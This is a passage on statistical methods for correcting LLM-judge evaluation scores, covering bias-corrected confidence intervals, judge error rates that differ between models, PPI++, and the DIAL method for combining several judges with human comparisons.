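In practice, an evaluator has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. A small error in $p$ changes the result by $1/J$ times as much, where $J=q_0+q_1-1$. For errors in $q_0$ and $q_1$, the factors are $(1-\hat\theta)/J$ and $-\hat\theta/J$. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its estimate and adding them up gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

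$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\,\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of answers that humans labelled wrong and right. Lee and colleagues also make minor adjustments for small samples.

If the judge marks 1,000 of the weak model's answers and people label 100 right and 100 wrong ones, the corrected interval is about 50% ± 10 points. Without correcting for the judge's mistakes, the interval would be 60% ± 3 points, which is narrower but excludes the true value. Judging more answers would narrow the corrected interval to ± 9 points at best, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

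In 10,000 simulations at each of 21 accuracy levels, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except near an accuracy of 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel out. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models tested, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

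#### Are the labels worth more on their own?

People could instead label 200 of the weak model's answers and use the average directly. That would give 50% ± 7 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge. For a model that is right half the time, correcting a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well is more precise than direct labelling only if the judge is correct at least about 85% of the time.

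Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. Small sets of labels may not be enough for other correction methods either. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested methods for correcting regression results based on model-written labels. It used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

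The case for correcting a judge's scores is stronger if the labels can be reused. The formula works even if the share of right answers differs between the labelled answers and the new ones, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. So in principle, an evaluator could label one model's answers and use those labels to correct the scores of every later model.

### When a judge's errors differ between models

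Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when the judge's error rates are not the same for both models. If they were the same, subtracting one corrected score from the other would give

$$\theta_A-\theta_B=\frac{p_A-p_B}{J}$$

Dividing by $J$ restores the gap that the judge's mistakes had shrunk, but it enlarges any other error as well. If the evaluator uses B's error rates for both models, A's estimated accuracy is off by

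$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are A's sensitivity and specificity minus B's. More labels for B don't reduce this error.

Fiedler tested the method on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 76.6% and Qwen2.5 7B had 71.8%, so Gemma was 4.8 points better. The judge, Mistral Large, recognised 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It saw each model's reasoning without the final answer, so some of these rejections may have been for unclear reasoning that led to a right answer. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

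| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Qwen's error rates used for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++ with twice as many labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The uncorrected judge picked the wrong model, and the shared correction made the mistake much larger. Correcting with each model's own error rates removed most of the error, but the interval was too wide to be useful because $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma.

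PPI++ (the letters stand for prediction-powered inference) starts with the model's accuracy on human-labelled answers. It then adjusts this figure by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new answers and on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative, so the estimate relies on the human labels instead of becoming unstable. It identified the right winner here but overstated the lead, and both intervals exclude the true value. PPI++ also needs labels for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of the method becomes biased if the labelled answers are easier or harder for the model than the new ones.

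Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values. In biology, an evaluator could have seen the problem in advance from these figures, since the difference was clearly not zero. But sharing one correction between models can still be unsafe when the difference is small enough to be due to chance. This was the case on mathematics questions, where the two models were 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B.

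Applying the same judge error rates to every model is especially risky when the judge has a self-preference bias. A judge that passes too many of its own wrong answers has a lower specificity for its own answers than for other models' answers, so error rates estimated from labels for another model's answers would leave the bias in place. Labels for the judge's own answers could correct it.

### Combining many judges with a few people

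Lee and Fiedler correct the average score of one judge at a time. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues) instead ranks many models using verdicts from several judges and a small number of human comparisons.

The method first fits a Bradley–Terry model with a separate order term for each judge. This gives every judge its own set of scores for the models, with the order effect removed. The method then splits these scores into a consensus and the main ways in which the judges disagree. Finally, it uses the human comparisons to adjust the consensus towards what people prefer.

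The adjustment can take two forms. In the anchored version, the human scores are the consensus multiplied by one number, so people's votes can stretch or shrink the gaps between models but can't reorder them, short of reversing the whole ranking. In the adaptive version, human comparisons can change the consensus itself. It chooses the scores that minimise

$$\text{misfit to human verdicts}+\lambda\times\text{misfit to LLM verdicts}$$

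A larger $\lambda$ gives the judges more weight relative to people. The method picks the $\lambda$ that should best predict each human verdict when that verdict is left out of the fit.

Anchoring needs few human comparisons because it estimates only one number from them, whereas ranking 20 models from human votes alone means estimating 19 score differences. With $n$ human comparisons, the expected loss in predictive accuracy from sampling error is about $1/(2n)$ for the anchored version and $19/(2n)$ for the human-only ranking. But if people's preferences don't match the consensus, the anchored version has an additional error that more human votes don't reduce, so with enough votes the human-only ranking is more accurate.

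Simulations with ten models show both sides of this trade-off. When the human preferences matched the judges' consensus exactly, anchoring raised the rank correlation with the true order from 0.75 to 0.98 with few human comparisons. In other simulations, the researchers made the judges' verdicts erratic from pair to pair and used 800 human comparisons. The correlation was then 0.89 for the human-only ranking, between 0.78 and 0.90 for the anchored ranking, and between 0.91 and 0.93 for the adaptive ranking.

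The method assumes that each judge's order effect is constant, so the researchers also tested what happens when it varies between pairs, as it seems to in real judges. When the variation was large, the method's error about doubled but remained less than half that of the human-only ranking.

For real data, Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges on three sets of human comparisons, Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. On Chatbot Arena, human votes alone needed 800 comparisons to give a usable ranking in every trial. With fewer, a model could, for example, win all its comparisons and get an infinite score. Both versions of the method agreed well with held-out human votes using far fewer human comparisons. When the researchers kept only 2,000 LLM verdicts, adding human votes improved the adaptive version but barely improved the anchored one.

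The correction aims to match human preferences, so if voters like long answers, the corrected ranking will also favour long answers. A consensus fitted to one group of prompts may also fail on another. Most of the Chatbot Arena prompts were in English. On the non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the overall consensus as a match for human preferences in every trial where the researchers could run it on the full set of labels. The test no longer rejected the consensus when they refitted it using only the non-English prompts.
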